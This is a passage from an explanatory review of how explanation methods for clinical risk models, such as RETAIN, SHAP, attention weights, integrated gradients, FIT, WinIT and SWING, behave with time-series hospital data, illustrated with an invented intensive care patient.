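| High lactate, hours 24–36 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| High lactate, hours 36–48 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Noradrenaline, hours 36–48 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.43 |

The contributions add up to 0.39. Subtracting 1 gives −0.61, and σ(−0.61) is 35%.

In this made-up model, noradrenaline lowers the predicted risk. This could happen if treated patients in the training data did better than untreated patients with the same lactate. A model trained on another hospital's data could easily have learned the opposite.

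If noradrenaline is deleted from the record and the weights stay the same, the total rises to 0.82 − 1 = −0.18 and the risk to 45.5%. But the networks that produced the weights had processed the noradrenaline entry, so deleting it can change the weights too. If α moved to (0.5, 0.5), for example, the two lactate results would contribute 0.25 and 0.45, and the total would be −0.30. Rerunning the model without the entry would then give a risk of 42.6% rather than 45.5%.

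The difference arises because the noradrenaline entry also shifted weight towards the later, more alarming time step, which raised the combined contribution of lactate from 0.70 to 0.82. The table lists the extra 0.12 under lactate, although it would not be there without the noradrenaline entry.

The mismatch can be worse. If deleting the drug moved α to (0.9, 0.1) and β to (0.3, 0.9), the risk would be 34.5%, slightly lower than before, even though noradrenaline had a clearly negative score.

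Choi and colleagues state that they define a contribution while "keeping α and β values fixed as the attention of doctors". The score therefore correctly describes how the sum was made up, given the weights. But the weights themselves depend on the input, so the score can't be read as the effect of leaving the entry out. It also doesn't explain why the weights were 0.2 and 0.8, which still come from a pair of recurrent networks.

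### SHAP and the choice of baseline

SHAP does let everything in the model move. It begins with a baseline, adds the patient's entries one at a time in some order, and notes how much the model's output changes with each addition. Then it averages each entry's change over all possible orders. As Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, write it, apart from small changes of notation, the score of entry k is

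φ_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S) ].

Here n is the number of entries, S ranges over every set of entries other than k, |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the output when only the entries in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which the entries in S, and no others, come before k.

For the toy model, we can use an empty record as the baseline and assume that α is (0.5, 0.5) when noradrenaline is missing and (0.2, 0.8) when it is present. On the log-odds scale, SHAP then gives the two lactate results scores of 0.175 and 0.585, and noradrenaline a score of −0.372. These add up to 0.388, as RETAIN's own scores do. Noradrenaline now has three defensible and correctly calculated scores for the same prediction: −0.43 with the weights fixed, −0.37 averaged over all orders, and −0.31 when it is deleted from the full record.

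The baseline matters just as much. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline prediction, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out, so they always describe a comparison. In *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality* (2023), the baseline is the mean prediction. For the same model and the same patient, noradrenaline may get a sizeable score if the mean covers everyone in the hospital, hardly any of whom are on the drug, but the score shrinks towards zero if the mean covers only patients in shock, nearly all of whom are on it.

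Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of baseline. The method adds up the model's sensitivity to each variable along a straight line from the baseline to the patient. The user picks the baseline, often zero, according to Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*. Zero is reasonable for a code, where it means the code was not recorded. But no living patient has a systolic pressure of zero, so a zero baseline makes little clinical sense for measurements unless the developer has rescaled them so that zero means average.

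The exact SHAP formula also quickly becomes impractical to compute, because three entries have eight subsets and 30 entries have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, which works with any kind of model, therefore estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the scores faster. On a task of predicting death in intensive care, *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) reports that Tree SHAP took a few minutes and Kernel SHAP took about 20 hours. Most intensive care models are boosted trees, which partly explains why SHAP is so common there.

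### The dispute over attention weights

RETAIN's α is an attention weight, and many developers have presented attention weights as explanations in themselves. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on recurrent networks that classify text. Two of the tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC, one to predict whether the patient had a diabetes code and the other to predict whether an anemia was acute or chronic.

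They first checked whether the words with high attention also mattered by other measures. One was the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to each word, and another was the change in output when they removed the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the two hospital tasks, τ was between 0.38 and 0.47. Attention and gradients agreed far better in a much simpler model that treated each word separately and averaged the results, with τ at 0.68 and 0.81.

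Then they changed only the attention weights of the trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, and frequently found them. They argued that if two completely different sets of highlighted words go with the same prediction, a doctor can't conclude that either set caused the prediction.

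Patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in their notes revealed the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words changed the prediction substantially.

The result for recognizing a diagnosis in a finished summary also holds for risk prediction. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on tasks that included predicting readmission within 30 days, death within a year and complications after hip or knee surgery. The τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for recurrent networks and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the simplest models.

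In the same study, replacing the learned attention with fixed weights from a logistic regression lowered the AUC for death within a year from 0.83 to 0.80 and raised it for knee surgery from 0.79 to 0.81. Yet the new weights could highlight quite different words. A logistic regression on word counts did about as well as the attention models on every task, so a hospital may have little reason to prefer the harder explanation.

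Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the altered attention weights. A trained model computes its attention with parts that were trained together with the rest of it, so weights that an experimenter inserts separately for each patient do not belong to any model that exists. They also thought Jain and Wallace set too strict a standard, because attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

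"Attention Is Not Not Explanation" reports that some of the original tasks were useless for testing attention weights, because a model with equal weights on every word did just as well. The hospital tasks were still usable, because equal weights reduced the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best.

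Next they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that handled each word on its own. For diabetes, its F1 score was 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. The learned weights evidently contain information about which words matter.

But Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, which removes their own main objection. They succeeded for diabetes and anemia, where the average prediction moved by less than two percentage points and accuracy held up, while the attention moved more than halfway to the maximum distance on their scale. These alternative models were harder to find than the results with hand-altered weights had suggested. Their attention weights also tended to work poorly when used to guide the simpler model, although for anemia they worked as well as the original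 weights.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They defend it mostly as a source of plausible explanations.

None of these experiments used RETAIN, and the results apply to it only in part. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arises because a recurrent network mixes all the words together before attention is applied, so a weight on one position no longer corresponds to one word. RETAIN applies its weights to embeddings that each contain only the codes of a single visit, and its score includes the sign and size of each code's effect as well as the attention. The criticism applies fully to a chart of α alone and less to the complete contribution score, but a second, equally accurate RETAIN could still have different weights and produce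 a different list.

### Testing scores by deleting entries

If an explanation method correctly identifies the entries that drove a prediction, deleting them should change the prediction. Fan and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea using MIMIC-IV. They trained three neural networks to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and ran up to six explanation methods on about 1,000 patients per task. They judged a method by whether the predicted probability fell a lot when they deleted the entries it ranked highest and hardly changed when they deleted those it scored as irrelevant.

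Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP both did better than a random ranking in all nine combinations of model and task. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than the random ranking in three of the nine. LIME alters a patient's record many times and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting predictions, while DeepLIFT is a faster relative of integrated gradients. A hospital that installed either one could show doctors a list no better than a random one.

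The best method overall multiplied attention weights by gradients, so that a weight counted only to the extent that the output responded to it. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where the model had attention, and ran about 15 times faster. Raw attention weights did less well. This fits the earlier dispute about attention, which is useful evidence about a model once something ties it to the output.

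Speed matters because a hospital may want explanations for every patient. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with Kernel SHAP, and they advise against using either method for neural networks. This advice doesn't apply to boosted trees, for which Tree SHAP is fast.

Deletion tests can mislead because a record with its most important entries missing may look like nothing in the training data, and the prediction can then change because the record is unusual. One remedy is to retrain the model on the reduced records, but that tests a different model. A better remedy, described in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024), is to include partly corrupted records in the training data from the start.

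Their main point is that an average can hide bad explanations. They applied DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to artificial time series and removed the 15% of each series that it ranked highest. The model's score fell by a respectable 0.66 on average. But among four examples they display, two had a large drop and two had almost none, and in the latter two the highlighted points were scattered across the whole series instead of gathered at the part that mattered. A small drop doesn't always mean a bad explanation, because the model's answer is harder to change for some series.

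A deletion test can also penalize a method for accurately measuring something different from what the test measures. In the toy example, RETAIN's scores predict 45.5% after the deletion because they hold α and β fixed. The test lets α and β change, and the model returns 42.6%. The test would mark the scores down for that difference, even though they are accurate for fixed weights.

### Disagreement between methods

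The clinicians who tolerated conflicting reasons for an accurate alert would often encounter such conflicts. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared SHAP and LIME on five kinds of model that sort patients by the stage of their liver disease. The two methods shared between one and four of their top five variables. Agreement was highest for random forests, at four out of five for every stage, and lowest for logistic regression, at an average of two and a half.

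Agreement is lowest for logistic regression, which is odd because it is the simplest model and anyone can look up its weights. The paper links the low agreement to logistic regression's more distinctive ranking of variables. The comparison may also be partly unfair, since a ranking over many patients and an explanation of one representative patient can differ without either being wrong.

In other studies, agreement between methods ranges from near-perfect to almost none. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME gave the same top three variables: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between any two of three methods was 0.11. The third method was permutation importance, which shuffles a variable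 among patients and measures the loss of accuracy. It describes the whole model, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match an explanation of individual predictions.

Explanation methods also agree more easily on a few dominant variables than on the many with small contributions. In the toy model, RETAIN and SHAP scores put the three entries in the same order of size, so a list of names would look identical under both methods even though the scores differed by up to 0.14.

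Some apparent disagreement between explanations comes from comparing different models. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of a logistic regression, a boosted tree model and a neural network at two Australian hospitals, and found mostly poor to moderate agreement about the top variables. For predicting that a patient would deteriorate within eight hours, length of stay ranked highest for the logistic regression and the boosted tree model, while level of consciousness ranked highest for the neural network. Each model had its own explanation method, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

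Two models can predict equally well from different variables when the variables carry much the same information. In an intensive care patient, falling blood pressure, rising lactate and noradrenaline often go together, and a model may rely on any of them. Summaries of a single measurement can overlap in the same way. In the 2020 paper that timed SHAP, SHAP and LIME gave very different scores to the lowest, average and highest values of the same consciousness scale. The paper treats this as a defect because the three values are so closely related.

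Whether related features should get similar contribution scores depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the model uses a patient's lowest consciousness value and ignores the average, a faithful explanation should give the two different scores. Someone who wants to know how much consciousness matters for survival should get similar scores for all the features that measure it, but that is a question about patients, and a contribution score for one model is not suited to answering it.

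LIME has a more basic problem. It draws its altered records at random, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that a small change in this sampling can produce a different explanation for the same patient. Such differences have no clinical meaning. A hospital can easily detect them by running LIME several times on the same record, and can then hide any entry that keeps dropping in and out of the list. LIME's scores also don't have to add up to the difference from a baseline, so there is no total to check them against.

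### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a paragraph about a risk score that reads like a clinician's note. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) showed clinicians such paragraphs alongside LIME, attention weights and examples of similar patients, all for predictions of death based on MIMIC-III admission notes. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) used standard machine learning models to predict death from the first 24 hours of data, then examined whether a language model could write explanations that were clinically plausible and kept "some alignment with SHAP attributions".

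Neither design tests whether a language model's written reasons reflect how it reached its own risk estimate. The first is a survey of what clinicians think of the explanations. In the second, the language model comments on a different model's prediction. There is still little direct evidence on this question for clinical risk estimates.

Agreement with SHAP scores is weak evidence that a language model's explanation reflects the predicting model. The language model may copy the scores if they are in its prompt, and even without them it may name lactate and blood pressure, because almost any text about dying patients in intensive care does. If SHAP itself misses what the predicting model used, agreement with it doesn't show that the explanation is right.

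This could go wrong for the toy patient. A language model asked to explain the 35% might well write that rising lactate and the need for noradrenaline point to worsening shock. An intensivist would find this plausible, but noradrenaline lowered the risk in the model that produced the 35%, so the explanation gets the sign of one of its two reasons wrong. A bar chart of the scores would have shown the correct sign.

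When the language model produces the risk estimate, researchers could use much the same checks as for any other method. They could delete the lactate results that its explanation cites and see whether the estimate falls, then delete entries the explanation doesn't mention and see whether the estimate stays the same. They could also change a detail that should not matter, such as the insurance code, and look for cases where the estimate changes but the explanation doesn't mention that detail. These checks are harder with prose than with a table of scores, because a phrase like "worsening shock" covers several entries without scoring any of them.

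## How the timing of data changes an explanation

The contribution scores described so far explain one prediction at one moment. In intensive care the model runs repeatedly, and a doctor who opens the record at hour 48 has probably seen an earlier score. She already knows the patient is ill and may mainly want to know what has happened since she last looked.

### Four questions about the same patient

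Suppose the invented patient also has chronic heart failure, which a doctor diagnosed years ago. The model estimated his risk at about 15% for the first day and a half. The estimate began to climb at hour 40, when his blood pressure started to fall, and reached 20% at hour 45. It jumped to 35% when the lactate result of 4.1 arrived at hour 46, and stayed there.

| Question at hour 48 | Answer for this patient |
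|---|---|
| Why is the risk high? | Heart failure, age and signs of shock |
| Why has it risen since hour 45? | The lactate of 4.1 |
| When did it turn? | Around hour 40 |
| Which trend matters? | The steady fall in systolic pressure |

Heart failure helps explain the level of predicted risk but not the rise, because the heart failure did not change. The noradrenaline had been running since hour 44, so the prediction at hour 45 already included it, but the drug is new information for a doctor who last checked at hour 36. An explanation of a rise therefore has to state the time from which the rise is measured.

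The same risk can be good or bad news, depending on the patient's earlier risk. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 50% risk of sepsis is an improvement for a patient who was at 90% and an alarming deterioration for one who was at 10%.

A simple chart of predicted risk over time shows when the risk changed direction, without contribution scores. The dashboard in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) displays such a chart for all of a patient's visits next to a list of risk factors.

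Trends are harder to explain because most methods score entries one by one, and blood pressure can fall slowly without any single reading looking alarming. *DynSurvX* (2026) partly addresses this by treating the importance of a variable and the period in which it mattered as separate levels of the explanation. A doctor could then see "systolic pressure, hours 40 to 46" instead of six separate readings.

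### Explaining a rise since the last round

*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) starts from a common situation in which a doctor gets an alert, some hours after her round, that a patient's risk has gone up. Dozens or hundreds of new results may have come in since the round, and she needs to know which few account for the rise.

Their main method is integrated gradients, but the baseline is the same patient with no change since the round, rather than zeros. The baseline keeps all data up to the round and replaces each later result with that test's last result up to that point. If the round was at hour 36, the invented patient's baseline has a lactate of 2.4 at hour 46 instead of 4.1.

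Moving gradually between the two values helps because a model's prediction can change sharply at one point and hardly at all elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a patient whose temperature has gone from 98°F to 102°F. A slight change at 102°F may not affect the predicted risk, but the path from 98°F crosses the fever threshold at 100.4°F, where the model may be sensitive.

The baseline keeps the times of all the tests, so the method assigns no importance to the fact that someone ordered an extra test. The team also restricted the explanations to about 40 laboratory tests and vital signs. They left out drugs because some, such as noradrenaline, accompany a high risk of death without causing it. This suits a doctor who wants to know how the patient is doing, but the explanation will omit noradrenaline even if the model relies on it.

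They also tried something simpler, which was to credit each change in risk to the result that had just arrived:

score at step t = p_t − p_(t−1),

where p_t is the predicted risk after step t. These scores add up exactly to the total rise, and later results never alter them. Unfortunately the predictions jump around a lot, so the scores do too. The team reduced the noise by penalizing sudden jumps during training.

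The evaluation compared the risk of death in hospital predicted for each patient 12 hours after admission with the risk predicted every two hours from then until hour 24. An alert went off if the risk had grown by at least half and reached at least 20%. An intensive care doctor and two medical students then judged whether each of more than 800 results from 40 alerts showed that the patient had got worse.

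The raters accepted 57% of the top three results from the adapted integrated gradients, 33% from attention weights and 24% from a random choice. They accepted 52% from a much simpler method, which looked up how much more common a given range of values was among patients who died. With only 40 alerts, the five-point difference between this method and the adapted integrated gradients could easily be due to chance.

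The predicted risk for one patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The simple method picked a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, which probably signaled risk only because patients on ventilators often have such a high level. Integrated gradients picked low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean blood pressure of 74, and the raters found all three convincing. Neither pressure was low enough by itself to require emergency action, but they had been at 72 and 95 for hours before they fell.

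However, the raters were judging the patient rather than the model, so the 57% measures the plausibility of the explanations. Hardt and colleagues also used one model to raise the alerts and others to produce the explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts.

A second test, on detecting kidney injury, came closer to having a known right answer. The team defined kidney injury by creatinine and urine output, so a correct explanation had to name one of these. Integrated gradients, the best method, ranked one of them first in 55% of cases, and plain gradients did so in 52%.

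### Crediting one observation with a change

FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, comes from some of the researchers behind the Toronto interviews. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, ask how much of the latest change in the prediction a single new observation could have produced by itself. FIT works as follows:

1. It takes the prediction now, p_t, and the prediction one step earlier, p_(t−1).
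2. It keeps the new observation x and replaces all the other new values with likely ones. A second model, called a generator, draws these from what it has learned about how patients' values develop.
3. It runs the risk model on several such records and averages the results to get p_x.
4. It computes the score I(x) = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) − KL(p_t ‖ p_x).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are identical. The first term measures the total change, and the second measures the part that x does not explain.

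When the invented patient's risk went from 20% to 35%, the whole change was 0.061. If the new lactate by itself would have brought the risk to 32%, 0.002 of that change is unexplained and lactate scores the remaining 0.059. If the latest blood pressure reading by itself would have brought it only to 22%, that reading scores 0.017. A negative score means the observation by itself would have taken the prediction further from its current value. The sign doesn't show whether the risk rose or fell, because a value that explains either change scores positive.

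Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on a model that predicts death within 48 hours, using MIMIC-III patients whose risk had changed dramatically. Removing the 50 observations FIT ranked highest for each patient lowered the AUROC by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next best method and 0.032 for RETAIN. But when they removed the top 5% of observations across all patients, FIT and DeepLIFT were practically tied, and several older methods did better than FIT on a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation.

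FIT compares an observation only with the change in the prediction at the same time step, so it misses delayed effects. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) showed this with artificial data in which the correct answer changed two steps after a spike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, FIT scored 0.80 for finding the spike without the delay and 0.002 with it.

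Their own method, WinIT, also deals with a related problem. If lactate was 4.1 at hour 46 and the table repeats that value at hours 47 and 48, deleting the cell for hour 46 removes almost nothing. WinIT therefore removes a variable over a whole stretch of time and subtracts the effect of removing a slightly shorter stretch:

I(a, b) = i(a to b) − i(a+1 to b).

Here i is the change in the prediction at time b when the variable is missing for the stretch in brackets. For the invented patient at hour 48, suppose removing lactate from hour 46 onwards lowers the risk by 13 points, from 35% to 22%. Removing it only from hour 47 lowers the risk by 1 point, to 34%, because the generator fills in values similar to the 4.1 recorded at hour 46. The observation at hour 46 gets the remaining 12 points. WinIT then averages an observation's scores over the predictions in a window after it, so an effect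 that takes a few hours to appear still counts.

Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) scores all the observations together by fitting a mask over the whole record, with a number between 0 and 1 for every cell. It blurs the cells with low numbers by replacing them with values based on neighboring times, then adjusts the mask until as few cells as possible are enough to preserve the prediction. Dynamask thus defines an observation's effect as whether the prediction holds without it, given everything else the mask keeps. Leung and colleagues note that almost all the numbers end up close to 0 or 1. A doctor can therefore see which entries Dynamask highlights but not much about how they rank in importance.

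A MIMIC-III model that predicts death from 48 hours of data had an AUC of 0.81. Removing the 50 observations per patient ranked highest by each explanation method lowered the AUC by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.082 for Dynamask, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients.

### Explaining the change itself

One way to explain a rise in predicted risk is to explain the earlier and later predictions separately, then subtract the earlier scores from the later ones. This is mathematically correct for methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, and the differences add up to the change in risk. Kim and colleagues show that subtraction does not work for Dynamask, because differences between its masks do not add up to the change in risk.

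Even when subtraction is valid, the scores may be too unstable for it to be very useful. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compared maps of contribution scores made five minutes apart for intensive care patients. The maps differed sharply, although a patient already in circulatory failure should not change much in five minutes.

Kim and colleagues treat the change in risk itself as a model output, so almost any explanation method can be applied to it. They also separate the change into the effects of new entries, older entries whose influence has shifted, and entries that have left the model's time window. For example, if a model uses only the last 24 hours of data, the invented patient's normal lactate from hour 6 leaves the window after hour 30, and his predicted risk may rise although nothing has happened to him.

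Their new method, SWING, also adapts integrated gradients. Its baseline is the patient's own data from one step earlier, and it moves to the current data through the actual records in between. It averages over two starting points so that the scores add up to the change in predicted risk. Unlike with FIT, the sign of a score shows whether an entry raised or lowered that risk.

SWING has the strongest results of the methods here. Kim and colleagues compared it with 14 others on a MIMIC-III model that predicts deterioration. When they removed the 50 entries each method ranked highest, one at a time, the prediction moved by a total of 23.9 on their scale for SWING, 19.6 for WinIT, 13.4 for integrated gradients, 11.7 for Dynamask and 3.4 for FIT. SWING took about a third of a second per explanation.

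For all 14 older methods, removing the 50 lowest-ranked entries moved the prediction more than removing the top 50 did, which is the opposite of what a good ranking should produce. Either none of these methods works for changes between adjacent hours or the test itself is flawed. The test fills gaps with the previous value, which resembles SWING's baseline and may favor it. SWING's lead also narrowed when the two predictions were six or 24 steps apart, and a doctor returning after a shift cares about intervals of that length. No clinician rated the explanations.

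Copied values can also lead a method to credit a test that nobody did. At hour 48, the invented patient's table may contain a lactate of 4.1 that the software carried forward from hour 46. A method that favors recent cells can then credit "lactate at hour 48". *DeltaSHAP*, an earlier method from the same group, avoids this by using only combinations of observed values.

### What to put in place of a removed value

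Almost every method in this section removes part of the record and fills the gap with some number. As with the deletion tests described earlier, the resulting record can be unlike anything in the training data. In a time series, this can happen even when the replacement is an ordinary value. For example, filling a gap with the hospital average could make a patient's lactate go from 4.0 to 1.9 and back to 4.1 within two hours, which is implausible.

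Kim and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing entries from a record depends on what fills the gaps. With the same model and the same ranking of entries, removal moved the prediction by 28.1 when they filled the gaps with zeros, 14.9 with averages and 13.0 with the previous value. More than half of the apparent effect with zeros thus seems to come from the choice of filler. A separate measure of how unrealistic the records were fell from 0.84 with zeros to 0.22 with averages and 0.09 with the previous value.

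Carrying the previous value forward assumes that the patient was stable, which is a strong assumption about someone whose lactate has been rising for 40 hours. Generators can continue the trend instead, and *DynSHAP* (2026) finds that filling gaps with values predicted from the rest of the record gives more realistic trajectories.

Realistic replacement values can, however, hide how much a model relies on a test. If falling blood pressure and noradrenaline make a high lactate very likely, a good generator will fill the gap with something like 3.9. The prediction then hardly changes, so lactate looks unimportant even if the model relies on it heavily. The result is a correct measure of what the lactate test added to the rest of the record, but it is misleading about what the model used.

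### Recent data and the onset of disease

Explanations of clinical models often highlight the latest data. When Choi and colleagues gave their RETAIN model a heart failure patient's visits in reverse order, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. In the original order, the early visits were mostly for skin problems and the later ones were for heart problems. Both findings might suggest that data near the onset of a disease matter most.

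The test shows that RETAIN uses the order of visits, because a model that only counts codes would have predicted the same risk for both orders. It shows little else, because it involved one patient and the reversed record is unrealistic, with heart disease disappearing from the chart and giving way to skin complaints. Reversing the visits also reverses every trend, so the test can't distinguish whether the model gives more weight to recent codes or responds to a worsening course.

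The explanation method can also make recent data seem important. Leung and colleagues found that integrated gradients mostly selected recent hours, while WinIT and Dynamask selected hours more evenly across the two days. They suspect this is because gradients fade as they pass back through many steps of a recurrent network. Hardt and colleagues derived the same effect for a simple model, in which an old input's influence can shrink or grow exponentially with its age. They also defined their own explanations to include only results since the last round.

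Tests of the methods can have the opposite bias. One common test deletes a highlighted value and all later values of the same variable. Highlighting hour 5 therefore deletes much more data than highlighting hour 45, so methods that tend to highlight early data score better. Leung and colleagues found that the relative standing of gradient methods changed when they stopped deleting once the value had clearly changed.

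A doctor cannot judge how close an entry is to onset, because at hour 48 nobody knows whether the patient will develop kidney failure at hour 60 or never. Researchers can count back from onset once they have the complete record, but at the bedside the only available reference point is the prediction time. Any measure that gives more weight to recent entries, including a measure of an attack, therefore has to count back from the prediction time.

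### Records aligned to the outcome

Counting back from the outcome also makes models look better than they are. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) used 49,909 adult admissions in MIMIC-III to build models that predict death in hospital. One model had an AUROC of 0.963 when it was trained and tested on the data available 24 hours before each patient died or went home.

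Predicting whether a patient will die or go home is easy with data from the day before the stay ends, because a patient who will go home tomorrow is usually almost well and one who will die tomorrow is often visibly dying. But a model can't be used this way on a real ward, because staff would need to know in advance when the stay will end to know when to run it. On tests that counted time forward from admission, a model trained on data counted backwards from the outcome had an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.882 for one trained on data counted forward from admission.

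The pattern was the same for predicting low potassium in the next 12 hours. A model trained and tested on data from 12 hours before each potassium test scored 0.897. In a realistic test, it scored 0.740, while a model trained from admission scored 0.829.

The same selection would probably make explanations look better too, although Sherman and colleagues did not study them. If every patient in the test is either about to die or about to leave, the values near the end of each record are extreme, and the explanations will be short, clear and medically convincing. A chart that averages contribution scores by "hours before death" will show them concentrated in the final hours. Halfway through a stay, patients' results are mixed, and explanations of the same model's predictions could look much less clear.

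This also weakens the evidence from RETAIN. Choi and colleagues used heart failure patients' records from the 18 months up to the diagnosis, so the last visits in those patients' training records always came just before the diagnosis. The model may have learned to rely on recent visits partly for that reason.

Sometimes a model's inputs show that its developer worked backwards from the outcome. Sherman and colleagues mention a published sepsis model that used the patient's length of stay, which nobody knows until the stay is over. They think data aligned to the outcome can still help researchers understand how a disease develops. An explanation based on such data is about the disease, and a doctor should not take it as a guide to what the model will detect before the outcome occurs.

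### When it happened and when someone charted it

An explanation can also change depending on whether the system dates an entry by when the event happened or when it was recorded. Suppose the invented patient's blood pressure dropped at hour 43, but the nurse was busy with the noradrenaline and entered the reading at hour 46, so the model could not react until then. If the explanation dates the reading to hour 43, the doctor may wonder why there was no alert for three hours. If it dates the reading to hour 46, she may think the pressure has only just dropped, possibly despite the drug.

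So the risk score changes at a different time from the patient's condition. Showing both times would solve most of the problem, if the hospital stores both.

Delays also affect which entry gets the credit for a change in predicted risk. Hardt and colleagues fed their model one result at a time. When a laboratory releases lactate, creatinine and potassium together, the software has to put them in some order. The method that credits each change to the latest result could then give the same results different scores depending on that order. Grouping results that arrive together would prevent this.

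### Risks from simulated futures

Some newer models learn to continue a patient's record event by event, much as a language model continues a text, rather than output a risk. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained such models on Epic Cosmos, a collection of de-identified records.

In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah summarize their January 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine* and describe how these models estimate risk. To estimate the risk of readmission within 30 days, the model might generate 100 possible futures for the patient and count those that contain a readmission. If 60 do, it reports a risk of 60%. Bedi, Fries and Shah stress that this is a frequency among simulations. Someone still has to check the model's calibration, which means checking whether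 60% of such patients are actually readmitted.

The count is also noisy. With 100 futures and a true simulated frequency of 60%, the reported risk will usually fall between 50% and 70%. A rise from 52% to 60% since yesterday could therefore be due to chance, in which case new data about the patient wouldn't explain it. Generating more futures reduces this noise but doesn't improve calibration.

One way to explain the 60% is to describe the futures. Perhaps 40 of the 60 readmissions follow an infection, while infections are rare in the 40 futures without a readmission. A doctor could act on that, for example by checking the patient's wound before discharge. But this only explains what the model predicts will happen, not which entries in the record led to that prediction.

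The other is to change an entry in the record, generate a new set of futures and count again. Like the removal methods above, this can produce unrealistic records, and it also takes a lot of computation. Distinguishing a five-point effect from chance would require roughly 770 futures for each version of the record, with a separate version for each entry tested. Contribution scores for a single generated event take less computation, but they don't explain the 60%, because each future is a long chain in which later events depend on earlier simulated ones. An explanation of a readmission on day 20 might be based on a fever on day 18 that exists only in the simulation.

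Some futures may also end before day 30. If ten of the 100 end early without a readmission, the risk could be 60 out of 100 (60%) or 60 out of 90 (67%), depending on whether those ten are counted. Bedi, Fries and Shah want developers to report how often futures end early. They also ask for checks on whether a model relies on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes. None of their five criteria requires an explanation of an individual patient's predicted risk, although the check for shortcuts comes close.

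With a simulator, a doctor can also edit a patient's record and see how the simulated futures change. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) suggests that simulation may make counterfactual predictions possible. For the invented patient, the doctor might delete the noradrenaline and find that more of his simulated futures end in survival. This would not show that stopping the drug would help him, and neither would a contribution score for the drug.

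## How different kinds of data change an explanation

A contribution score for noradrenaline should be interpreted differently from one for lactate, because noradrenaline is a treatment that a doctor gave and lactate is a laboratory measurement. Several explanation methods come from image recognition, where the inputs have much more in common than the entries in a health record. Every pixel in a photograph is a measurement of light on the same scale from the same camera, and nobody has to act on a single pixel.

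| Entry | What it means | How it can mislead | What a doctor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code for diabetes | Someone gave the patient this diagnosis | The disease may have begun years before the code | Confirm the diagnosis |
| Potassium of 5.9 mmol/L | The concentration in one blood sample | Blood cells that burst in the tube raise the value | Repeat the test or treat the patient |
| Order for noradrenaline | A doctor decided to treat low blood pressure | The patient may never have received the drug | Review the decision |
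| "No sign of sepsis" in a note | A doctor's judgment at the time | A method may credit the word "sepsis" and miss the "no" | Read the whole note |

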